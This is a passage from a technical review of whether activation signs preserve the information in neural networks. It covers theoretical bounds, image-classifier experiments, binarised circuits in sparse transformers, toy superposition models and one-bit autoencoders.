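disagreement rate ≤ (C − 1) · E[Z⁻²].

The proof assumes that there are no exact ties between classes. It doesn't require Gaussian activations or independent neurons.

With ten classes, the bound is 9/Z² if every input has the same Z. A disagreement rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until Z exceeds 3. The group also gives a stronger bound, 2(C − 1) · E[exp(−Z²/2)], for residuals whose extreme values are as rare as those of a Gaussian.

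| Z for every input | General bound | Bound with Gaussian-like tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.09 | Below 10⁻²⁰ |

In a real dataset, Z varies across inputs, and the inputs with the lowest Z dominate the average. If 90% of inputs have Z = 10 and the other 10% have Z = 1, the general bound is 0.98, so a high median Z does not guarantee a low bound.

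The typical residual r is also hard to measure, since very few images share a complete sign pattern in a wide layer. Göring and colleagues estimated it from the variance of each neuron's magnitude, assuming that the neurons' errors are uncorrelated. In medium-sized networks on SVHN, the squared residual averaged 1.5 to 3 times this estimate. With a factor of 3, a measured score of 4 would correspond to a true score of 2.3, which is too low for the general bound to be informative. The tails were Gaussian-like in layers up to about 128 neurons wide, but less so in wider layers.

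Z is more useful as an empirical predictor. In 360 feedforward SiLU networks on CIFAR-10, disagreement fell steadily as the median Z rose, and networks of different widths and depths lay on about the same curve. Networks with a single hidden layer scored below 0.23 even with 4,096 neurons.

### How the score grows with width

The theory predicts that Z grows with the square root of the width. If each neuron's sign favours the predicted class by m on average, d neurons produce a sign-only margin of d·m. The residual is a sum of d errors that partly cancel. If these are uncorrelated and have a typical size of σ, their sum is about √d·σ. The ratio is then

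Z = (m/σ)·√d.

With m equal to a tenth of σ, 100 neurons give a score of 1 and 1,600 give a score of 4. Depth also matters. Göring and colleagues found that with one hidden layer, the signs hardly favour the right class, so m is close to zero and extra neurons don't help. On SVHN, with 128 neurons per layer, the sign-only version agreed with the full network on about 50% of images at two layers and 85% at four.

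The published scores for CIFAR-10 grow much more slowly than √d:

| Width | Growth predicted by √d | SiLU, 6 layers | SiLU, 12 layers | tanh, 6 layers | tanh, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1× | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 2× | 5 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 4× | 7 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 8× | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A 64-fold increase in width should raise the score eightfold, but it only roughly doubled the SiLU scores and left the tanh scores unchanged or slightly lower. The average advantage m may shrink relative to σ as networks get wider, and correlated errors could also slow the growth. If the neurons' errors had a positive correlation of 0.05 in the example above, Z could not exceed 0.45 at any width. Göring and colleagues found average absolute correlations of at most 0.10 in networks up to a width of 256, but up to about 0.6 in some wider networks. Correlations of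 opposite sign can cancel, so these averages do not determine the effect on Z.

### Low scores for robust networks

At Z = 0.5, the bound for tanh networks is 36, which rules out nothing, yet these networks lost only about 2 points when every magnitude was replaced. A low Z means the theorem can't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't show that a network depends on magnitudes. Residual networks also have modest Z scores even though they are robust. The group attributes this to skip connections, which make the final magnitudes depend on many earlier layers and so enlarge the residual.

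For tanh, Göring and colleagues blame a small sign-only margin. Writing the two sign-conditional means as μ̄(1 + δ) and μ̄(1 − δ), where δ measures the asymmetry and is large for SiLU, turns the sign-only logit into

Σ w_cj μ̄ⱼ sⱼ + Σ w_cj μ̄ⱼ δⱼ + b_c.

The middle sum comes from the asymmetry, and it vanishes for tanh because δ is about zero. The group argues that this term enlarges SiLU's margins.

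But the term is the same for every input. If it adds 1 to the margin of cats over dogs, it subtracts 1 from the margin of dogs over cats, so it can't enlarge both. The measured margins are two to three times as large for SiLU in many of the networks, but the constant term alone doesn't explain why. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that its effect depends on how it lines up with the class weights. They also report that the residual noise was larger for SiLU in 118 of 120 configurations, which would leave the margin as the only cause. But the noise was larger for tanh in three of the eight configurations they list in detail, including both networks with 4,096 neurons per layer.

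### From image classifiers to language models

All these results come from classification on small image benchmarks (MNIST, SVHN and the CIFAR datasets). Göring and colleagues leave larger networks and language models to future work. They describe the two corruption experiments only for feedforward networks and ResNet-18, but in their summary they also list vision transformers as passing.

The closest test in a language model used activations with two levels, though not signs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. Only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. The researchers gave each neuron few connections to make its role easier to understand.

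They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. This left a small circuit of nodes. Each node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream.

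They then restricted every node in the circuit to two values, l and r. An activation below the midpoint (l + r)/2 became l, and any other became r. To find starting values for l and r, they tried cuts at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the node's lowest and highest activations, and averaged the activations on each side. Training then adjusted l and r while a smooth function gradually turned into the step function. They measured the average loss on the tasks after training.

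This test avoids the objection about forced signs, because each node computes its value from the reduced outputs of earlier nodes, without restoring the clean pattern. In other respects it is easier than keeping signs, because the cut need not be at zero and training set both levels of every node to suit the task.

Gao and colleagues found that they could often reduce a circuit's activations to two values, but the results were very noisy. The loss after the reduction tended to be lower in models with more total weights and in models with more non-zero weights, even though having more non-zero weights made the circuits larger. The activations of a small circuit are therefore not necessarily easy to reduce to two values.

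The individual circuits show when two activation levels are enough. In the quotation-mark task, one neuron is positive after an opening double quotation mark and negative after a single one, so its sign gives the answer. A later node in the same circuit is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Its sign is enough for the task, but on ordinary code it couldn't distinguish text inside a string from text outside one.

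Another task requires the model to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and stores the nesting depth as the size of a single coordinate. A later attention head compares that size with a threshold. Before this comparison, the coordinate has three meaningful levels (outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list), which two values cannot represent. The researchers confirmed the role of the magnitude by making the lists longer, which diluted the average and caused the full model to close nested lists with too few brackets.

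The result may not extend to ordinary language models. *Weight-sparse transformers* also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each node non-zero. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), a later study of a sparse model that OpenAI released, argues that on/off thresholds are meaningful there because most outputs of its feedforward blocks are exactly zero. In a standard transformer these outputs vary continuously, and a threshold would fall in the middle of the distribution.

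## The metrics compared in toy models of superposition

In a toy model, researchers choose the features and know which are active on every input, so they can check directly whether the signs of the activations identify the right ones. They can't do this for a trained language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. Some toy models are also small enough for researchers to calculate the metrics by hand.

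### The toy autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass n features through d coordinates, with d smaller than n, and then recover them. The input x lists the strengths of the n features. Each strength is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The encoder is linear and the decoder reuses its weights:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. To estimate the feature's value x′ᵢ, the decoder takes the inner product of h with wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. When only one feature is active, negative interference adds no error because the ReLU removes it. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it lowers the outputs for active features too.

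When the network had two coordinates for five features of unequal importance, how it stored them depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in a coordinate each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

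Shi and colleagues show why storing features in opposite pairs can reduce error. Suppose two features are each on independently with probability p and otherwise off, and there is only one coordinate to store them in. Storing one feature and always answering zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing them with opposite signs fails only when both are on, and then it misses both, so the expected error is 2p². For p = 0.05, that is 0.005 instead of 0.05. The opposite pair has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

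### Two features in one coordinate

Let W = (1, −1), so that h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each input activates exactly one of the two features, with equal probability, at a strength drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The sign of h then always identifies the active feature, so two inputs have a Hamming similarity of 1 if they share an active feature and 0 if they don't.

The cosine between h and its sign is also 1, because a vector with one coordinate can only point in two directions and the sign preserves which one. With one scale factor per vector, the squared error is zero, but only because the scale factor is |h|, so the scaled copy keeps all the information in h.

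With one scale factor for the whole dataset, the copy is always +0.5 or −0.5. The strengths have a variance of 1/12 and a mean square of 1/3, so the relative squared error is

(1/12) / (1/3) = 0.25.

Reducing the activations to signs loses a quarter of the squared signal, although the signs still identify every feature. All of this loss comes from variation in the features' strength, so it would be zero if the features were only on or off.

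A linear probe gives another set of numbers. Predicting the strength of feature 1 from the sign alone gives an R² of 0.60. A linear probe on h itself reaches only 0.80, because it has to fit the negative values that belong to feature 2, while a ReLU recovers the strength exactly. Half of the 0.40 that the sign probe misses is therefore out of reach for any linear probe on this coordinate. (Shi and colleagues' lower limit for linear decoders, one half, applies to features that switch on independently.)

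Patching the dataset-scale copy into the decoder produces 0.5 for the active feature and 0 for the other. The top output never changes, so top-1 agreement is perfect, and the output has the same 25% squared error as the hidden state. The toy model outputs strengths, not probabilities, so KL divergence doesn't apply.

Inputs with no active feature change this result. Suppose one of the two features is active on 10% of inputs and neither is active on the rest, where h is exactly zero. A one-bit code must record each of those zeros as positive or negative. The mean magnitude falls to 0.05, and the copy with one dataset-wide scale factor now loses 92.5% of the squared signal. The loss returns to 25% if the code has a third value for zero and the magnitude is averaged over only the non-zero cases. Inputs with no active feature are common when features are sparse, so the rule for zeros can matter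 more than the magnitudes.

Opposite pairs do appear in trained models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports two pairs of feature directions in one toy model with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. A sparse autoencoder trained on that model's hidden states learned one direction for each pair and fired only on the positive side, so it never responded to one of the two features. Judged by direction alone, it appeared to have recovered both. A sign-only copy would instead keep the two features apart but lose their strengths.

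### Five features in two coordinates

In the next example, five unit directions lie 72 degrees apart in a plane, starting at 10 degrees. Again, one feature is active at a time, and all five are equally frequent. The sign pattern shows only which quadrant the vector is in, and every sign-only copy lies on that quadrant's diagonal.

| Feature | Direction | Sign pattern | Angle to its copy | Cosine | Relative squared error |
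|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | (+1, +1) | 35° | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 82° | (+1, +1) | 37° | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 154° | (−1, +1) | 19° | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 226° | (−1, −1) | 1° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 298° | (+1, −1) | 17° | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The mean cosine is 0.90, well above the Gaussian value of 0.80, and the mean error is 0.18. But features 1 and 2 have the same sign pattern, so a decoder that sees only the signs cannot distinguish them and identifies the active feature at most 80% of the time. This limit depends on how often each feature is active. If feature 2 accounted for only 1% of inputs, a decoder that always guessed feature 1 for their shared pattern would be right 99% of the time.

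Rotating the axes cannot separate all five features, since there are only four quadrants. Each quadrant is 90 degrees wide, so it always contains at least one of the feature directions, and exactly one quadrant contains two. Turning the plane by another 10 degrees separates features 1 and 2 but merges 2 with 3. The mean cosine stays between 0.89 and 0.90 over all rotations, so it cannot be used to tell which pair has merged.

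Hamming similarity is accurate on average here but unreliable for individual pairs. Under the angle rule, features 72 degrees apart should agree on 60% of signs, and the five neighbouring pairs average 0.60. However, one pair scores 1 and the other four score 0.5.

A probe for feature 1 on the sign patterns gives inputs with feature 2 the same score as inputs with feature 1, and it can give inputs with the other three features lower scores. The AUC is then (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. The probe cannot distinguish feature 1 from feature 2 at all, even though this AUC would normally count as good detection. On the intact vectors, a linear probe separates every feature from the rest if all strengths are equal. If strengths vary between 0 and 1, it makes some errors because a weak feature 1 can score lower than a strong feature 2.

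Patching shows the confusion in the network's output. When feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the decoder has no bias, the intact vector produces outputs of 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for feature 2, while the least-error copy produces 0.67 and 0.65. When feature 2 is active, the copy still produces a slightly higher output for feature 1, so the network's top output is wrong for one feature in five.

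The next table compares the two examples, with strengths uniform on [0, 1] in both.

| Metric | Opposite pair | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the signs | 1 | 0.90 |
| Squared error, one scale factor per vector | 0 | 0.18 |
| Squared error, one scale factor for the dataset | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Active feature identified from the signs | 100% | At most 80% |
| Lowest AUC for any feature | 1 | 0.875 |
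| Top-1 agreement after patching | 100% | 80% |
| Top-2 agreement after patching | 100% | 100% |

In these two cases a higher cosine goes with better identification, but either metric can be high while the other is low. Two features at 44 and 46 degrees each have a cosine of 0.9998 with their signs, but they share a sign pattern, so identification is no better than guessing between them. In 100 dimensions, features along (1, 0.001, …, 0.001) and (−1, 0.001, …, 0.001) have cosines of only about 0.11 with their signs, but the sign of the first coordinate always distinguishes them.

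Some failures in the pentagon occur even without the reduction to signs. If features 1 and 4 are both active at strength 1, their sum equals the vector for feature 5 at strength 0.62. A decoder with the complete vector can't tell these cases apart unless it also uses the fact that one of them is rare. Any score for a reduction to signs should therefore appear beside the score for the complete vector.

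### Trained models with 5 and 20 coordinates

Nalagatla and colleagues trained five versions of the toy autoencoder and tested both detection and reconstruction. For detection, they scored each feature by how well the signs of h matched that feature's usual pattern, and compared this score with the projection of h onto the feature's direction. They counted a feature as detected if the AUC was above 0.7. For reconstruction, they replaced the magnitudes in each hidden vector with their mean and ran the result through the trained decoder.

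In the table, s is the chance that a feature is active, which the group calls sparsity. The variance of the features decreases as s decreases. R² is the share of the features' importance-weighted variance that the decoder explains. The error ratio is the decoder's squared error with the sign-only copy of the vector divided by its squared error with the intact vector.

| n, d, s | Features represented | Detected from signs | Detected by projection | R², intact | R², sign-only | R² kept | Error ratio |
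|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 5, 0.05 | 16 | 100% | 100% | 0.856 | 0.597 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 40, 5, 0.02 | 16 | 100% | 100% | 0.905 | 0.625 | 69% | 4.0 |
| 100, 5, 0.01 | 17 | 88% | 88% | 0.902 | 0.570 | 63% | 4.4 |
| 100, 20, 0.05 | 41 | 100% | 100% | 0.975 | 0.546 | 56% | 17.9 |
| 200, 20, 0.02 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.431 | 44% | 36 |

None of the models represents all of its features, even though the directions overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this partial representation. The detection and reconstruction scores cover only the features that each model represents.

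The third model is the worst by detection, and the other four tie. The last model is the worst by both R² kept and the error ratio, which put the five models in the same order. But between the first and last models, R² kept falls by about a third, while the error ratio rises roughly thirteenfold.

Most of that rise comes from the intact vectors. The sign-only copy's unexplained variance grows from 0.40 to 0.57, a factor of 1.4, while the intact vector's shrinks from 0.144 to 0.017, a factor of 8.5. Nalagatla and colleagues prefer R² because a ratio can swing widely when its denominator is near zero. The ratio is still informative for someone who wants to replace the intact vector with its sign-only copy, because it shows how much accuracy they would lose.

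Ranking the models by raw squared error gives yet another order. The third model has the lowest sign-only error of the five, 0.00196, but the worst detection. Its features are active on only 1% of inputs, so there is little variance to lose. The first model's error is five times as large, although its signs explain a slightly higher share of the variance.

Detection ranks the models differently because a feature can be easy to detect from the signs even when its reconstructed strength is far off. Reducing the activations to signs doesn't explain why two features went undetected in the third model, since projection detected the same number of features.

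### A lenient threshold and a generous scale factor

An AUC of 0.7 means that 30% of comparisons between inputs with and without the feature are wrong. In the pentagon, both merged features would pass this test with an AUC of 0.875, and the table would show 100% detection. The claim that signs match projection is based only on how many features passed, so a feature with an AUC of 0.72 from signs and 0.99 from projection would count as a match.

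Five signs form 32 patterns, enough to give each of 16 features its own pattern and leave one for the empty input. But 16 features form 120 pairs, so five signs can't identify every pair of active features. Twenty signs form about 1.05 million patterns, while 41 features have about 0.86 million combinations of up to five. Twenty signs are therefore enough to give each of these combinations its own pattern, although training isn't guaranteed to find such an encoding.

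The per-vector scale factor improves the reconstruction scores. If one feature is active at strength f, then h = f·wᵢ, and the mean magnitude of h is f times a constant. The scale factor therefore preserves the feature's strength exactly, up to that constant. On these inputs, it keeps the most useful part of the magnitudes, which Nalagatla and colleagues describe as "discarded entirely".

Such inputs are common. If features switch on independently, exactly one represented feature is active on 66% to 92% of the non-empty inputs in the five-coordinate models, and on 30% and 61% in the 20-coordinate models. Using a single scale factor for the whole dataset would be a stricter test, and would probably lower the R² most in the narrow models. In the opposite-pair example, switching to a single factor was enough to raise the loss from zero to 25%.

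The models also differ in how many features are active together, which makes it harder to attribute the lower R² in the wider models to width. These differences can't fully explain the lower R², because the first and last models have the highest and lowest R² kept but similar averages of 0.8 and 0.9 active represented features per input. Width by itself contributes a little, since the expected squared error of the copy for a vector in a random direction rises from 0.29 with 5 coordinates to 0.35 with 20. The decoder's bias may account for some of the rest. Narrow models need a strong negative bias to suppress interference, and the same bias would remove some of the false readings that a sign-only copy creates.

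All five models come from a single random seed, which is a particular weakness for a test of signs. As with the residual stream, rotating the hidden layer by an orthogonal matrix M leaves the output unchanged:

(MW)ᵀ(MW) = WᵀMᵀMW = WᵀW.

The loss therefore doesn't favour any set of axes. Where training settles depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, and the signs of the activations depend completely on where it settles. Elhage and colleagues also found that training often got stuck in poor arrangements when there were only two coordinates, so they had to fit each model several times and keep the best.

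The published numbers suggest how much the axes could matter. In both models with 16 represented features, the mean absolute cosine between feature directions is 0.333. One known arrangement has exactly this value. Take all vectors of five +1s and −1s with an even number of −1s, of which there are 16. Each has a cosine of 0.2 with ten of the others and −0.6 with the remaining five, and

(10 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.6) / 15 = 0.333.

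This arrangement also suits the decoder, since the ReLU removes the negative overlaps and a modest bias removes the overlaps of 0.2. Nalagatla and colleagues don't identify the arrangement, so this is an inference from the averages. If the inference is right, some rotation of each trained model would make every feature direction a sign pattern. A sign-only copy of any single active feature would then be exact, whereas on randomly chosen axes it would lose 29% of the squared length on average. Rotating the trained hidden states many times and reporting the range of scores would need no retraining.

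### Mutual information between signs

Nalagatla and colleagues also use the toy models to argue that real transformers are less tightly packed. Their evidence is the mutual information between the signs of two coordinates,

I(Sᵢ; Sⱼ) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

summed over the four combinations of signs a and b. The maximum is 1 bit. Balanced signs that match 65% of the time share about 0.07 bits, and those that match 52% of the time share about 0.001.

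| Hidden states | Mean mutual information per pair |
|---|---|
| Toy models, 5 coordinates | 0.043–0.071 bits |
| Toy models, 20 coordinates | 0.0056–0.0063 bits |
| Four language models, single tokens | 0.0003–0.0036 bits |
| Four language models, running text | 0.0005–0.0011 bits |

The mean absolute cosine between feature directions falls too, from about 0.33 in the narrow toy models to between 0.05 and 0.07 in the wide ones. The group concludes that overlap between features results from a tight bottleneck and that real transformers don't appear to be in that regime, but they do not reject superposition. They also describe the wide toy models as within the range of real transformers, but even the lower value is about 1.5 times the highest language-model mean.

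Low mutual information can't support this conclusion, because it can occur with any degree of packing. In the arrangement of 16 features just described, on its natural axes, any two signs are independent when one feature is active at a time and all are equally frequent. The mutual information is therefore zero for every pair, even though there are 3.2 features per coordinate. The signs are dependent only when all five are considered together, since the first four determine the fifth.

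Adding features can even lower the score. If n features point in random directions and one is active at a time, the expected mutual information between two signs is about 0.72/n bits, regardless of the number of coordinates. Cosines between features are similarly misleading because they shrink as the number of coordinates grows. The root-mean-square cosine between n directions in d coordinates is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), and a well-spread set can reach this minimum.

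| Features | Coordinates | Features per coordinate | Minimum root-mean-square cosine | Expected mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.38 | 0.045 bits |
| 41 | 20 | 2.1 | 0.16 | 0.018 bits |
| 25,600 | 2,560 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.00003 bits |

The model in the last row is the most tightly packed and has by far the smallest cosine and mutual information. All four language models score above 0.00003 bits, so their low values are not evidence that they hold fewer features per coordinate than the toy models.

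The toy models' mean cosine also falls partly because most pairs of directions in the wide models barely overlap. With 41 directions in 20 coordinates, the root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.16, but the mean absolute cosine is 0.052. A few pairs must therefore overlap strongly, as vectors pointing in opposite directions do. The number of features per dimension, which measures packing more directly, fell much less, from 3.2–4.1 to 2.2–2.5.

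Empty inputs may explain some of the difference between the toy models. The formula allows only two values per sign, so a hidden state of all zeros has to count as all positive or all negative, which makes the signs agree on every empty input. With independent features, 36% to 45% of inputs are empty in the narrow models and at most 2% in the wide ones. Even if the signs were balanced and independent on all other inputs, the empty inputs would produce about 0.05 to 0.065 bits in the narrow models and almost none in the wide ones. Nalagatla and colleagues don't state whether they excluded empty inputs.

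Neuroscientists have met the same problem with pairwise measurements. *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014) describes recordings by Schneidman and colleagues from 40 cells in a salamander's retina, with the network's state represented by one bit per cell. Most correlations between cells were weak, and treating the cells as independent worked well for many pairs but failed completely for the whole population. The original paper's title states the conclusion: *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*.

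More direct evidence suggests that language models pack features tightly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the same toy autoencoder in which features differ in frequency, and controlled superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. When the network represented nearly all features with overlapping directions, its loss was inversely proportional to the number of coordinates for a wide range of feature frequencies. They attribute this to geometry, since the squared overlaps between directions shrink in the same proportion. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and matched these predictions. Any two features in a wide, crowded model should therefore overlap only weakly.

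Nalagatla and colleagues offer an alternative account of how a model could hold so many concepts. They define a feature as a set of coordinates with specified signs. D coordinates allow 3^D − 1 such sets, or about 10^1,220 for D = 2,560. But most of these sets cannot vary independently, and the formula counts possible descriptions, which far outnumber the inputs that signs can distinguish. Two coordinates, for example, allow eight sets (four that fix one sign and four that fix both) but only four sign patterns, too few for the pentagon's five features.

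Shi and colleagues use a stricter criterion for superposition, from Prieto and colleagues (2026). The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. If there are more recoverable features than coordinates, the model represents more than one feature per coordinate on average, regardless of the mutual information between signs. Applying this criterion to a language model would require a list of its features, and such a list is available only for the toy models.

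### Networks trained with one-bit hidden layers

All of these toy models were trained with the full hidden vector, which was reduced to signs only afterwards. A network trained with signs in its hidden layer could learn an arrangement of features better suited to them. No toy-model study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues this way, but there is older theory on similar networks.

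*Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods* (Shevchenko, Kögler et al., 2022) derives the best possible compression of Gaussian data by a two-layer autoencoder with a sign activation function, and shows that gradient methods reach it. Gaussian data has no sparse features for the network to exploit. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko et al., 2024) studies autoencoders with a one-bit hidden layer on sparse Gaussian data, and proves that gradient descent converges to a solution that makes no use of the sparsity.

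This is the opposite of the result in the toy autoencoder, where sparsity determined how many features the network kept. The decoder may explain the difference. Kögler and colleagues proved that adding a denoising function to their shallow network lowers the loss on sparse data, and a suitable decoder with several layers lowers it further. The ReLU and bias in Elhage and colleagues' model similarly remove small false readings.

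The same work found evidence that, for more general data, the result of training changes abruptly at a critical level of sparsity. Below that level, training ends with a uniformly random rotation of the input before the signs are taken, so each sign mixes all the inputs. Above it, each sign records one input coordinate.

Recent work with binary codes has mostly used real language models. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder that turns a model's hidden states into one-bit features with a step function. Training minimises the entropy of these bits over batches of inputs, which pushes the features to be sparse and independent of each other. The method produced more interpretable features than any of the baselines. Like the bits in Quirke and colleagues' work, its bits describe learned features, so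 the result doesn't show what the signs of the original coordinates would preserve. Researchers could train a toy model with known features twice, once with a sign function in the hidden layer and once without, to separate the information loss caused by the one-bit limit from the loss caused by imposing it after training. For five equally frequent features in two coordinates, even the model trained with the sign function could identify at most 80% of inputs, because two signs have only four patterns.
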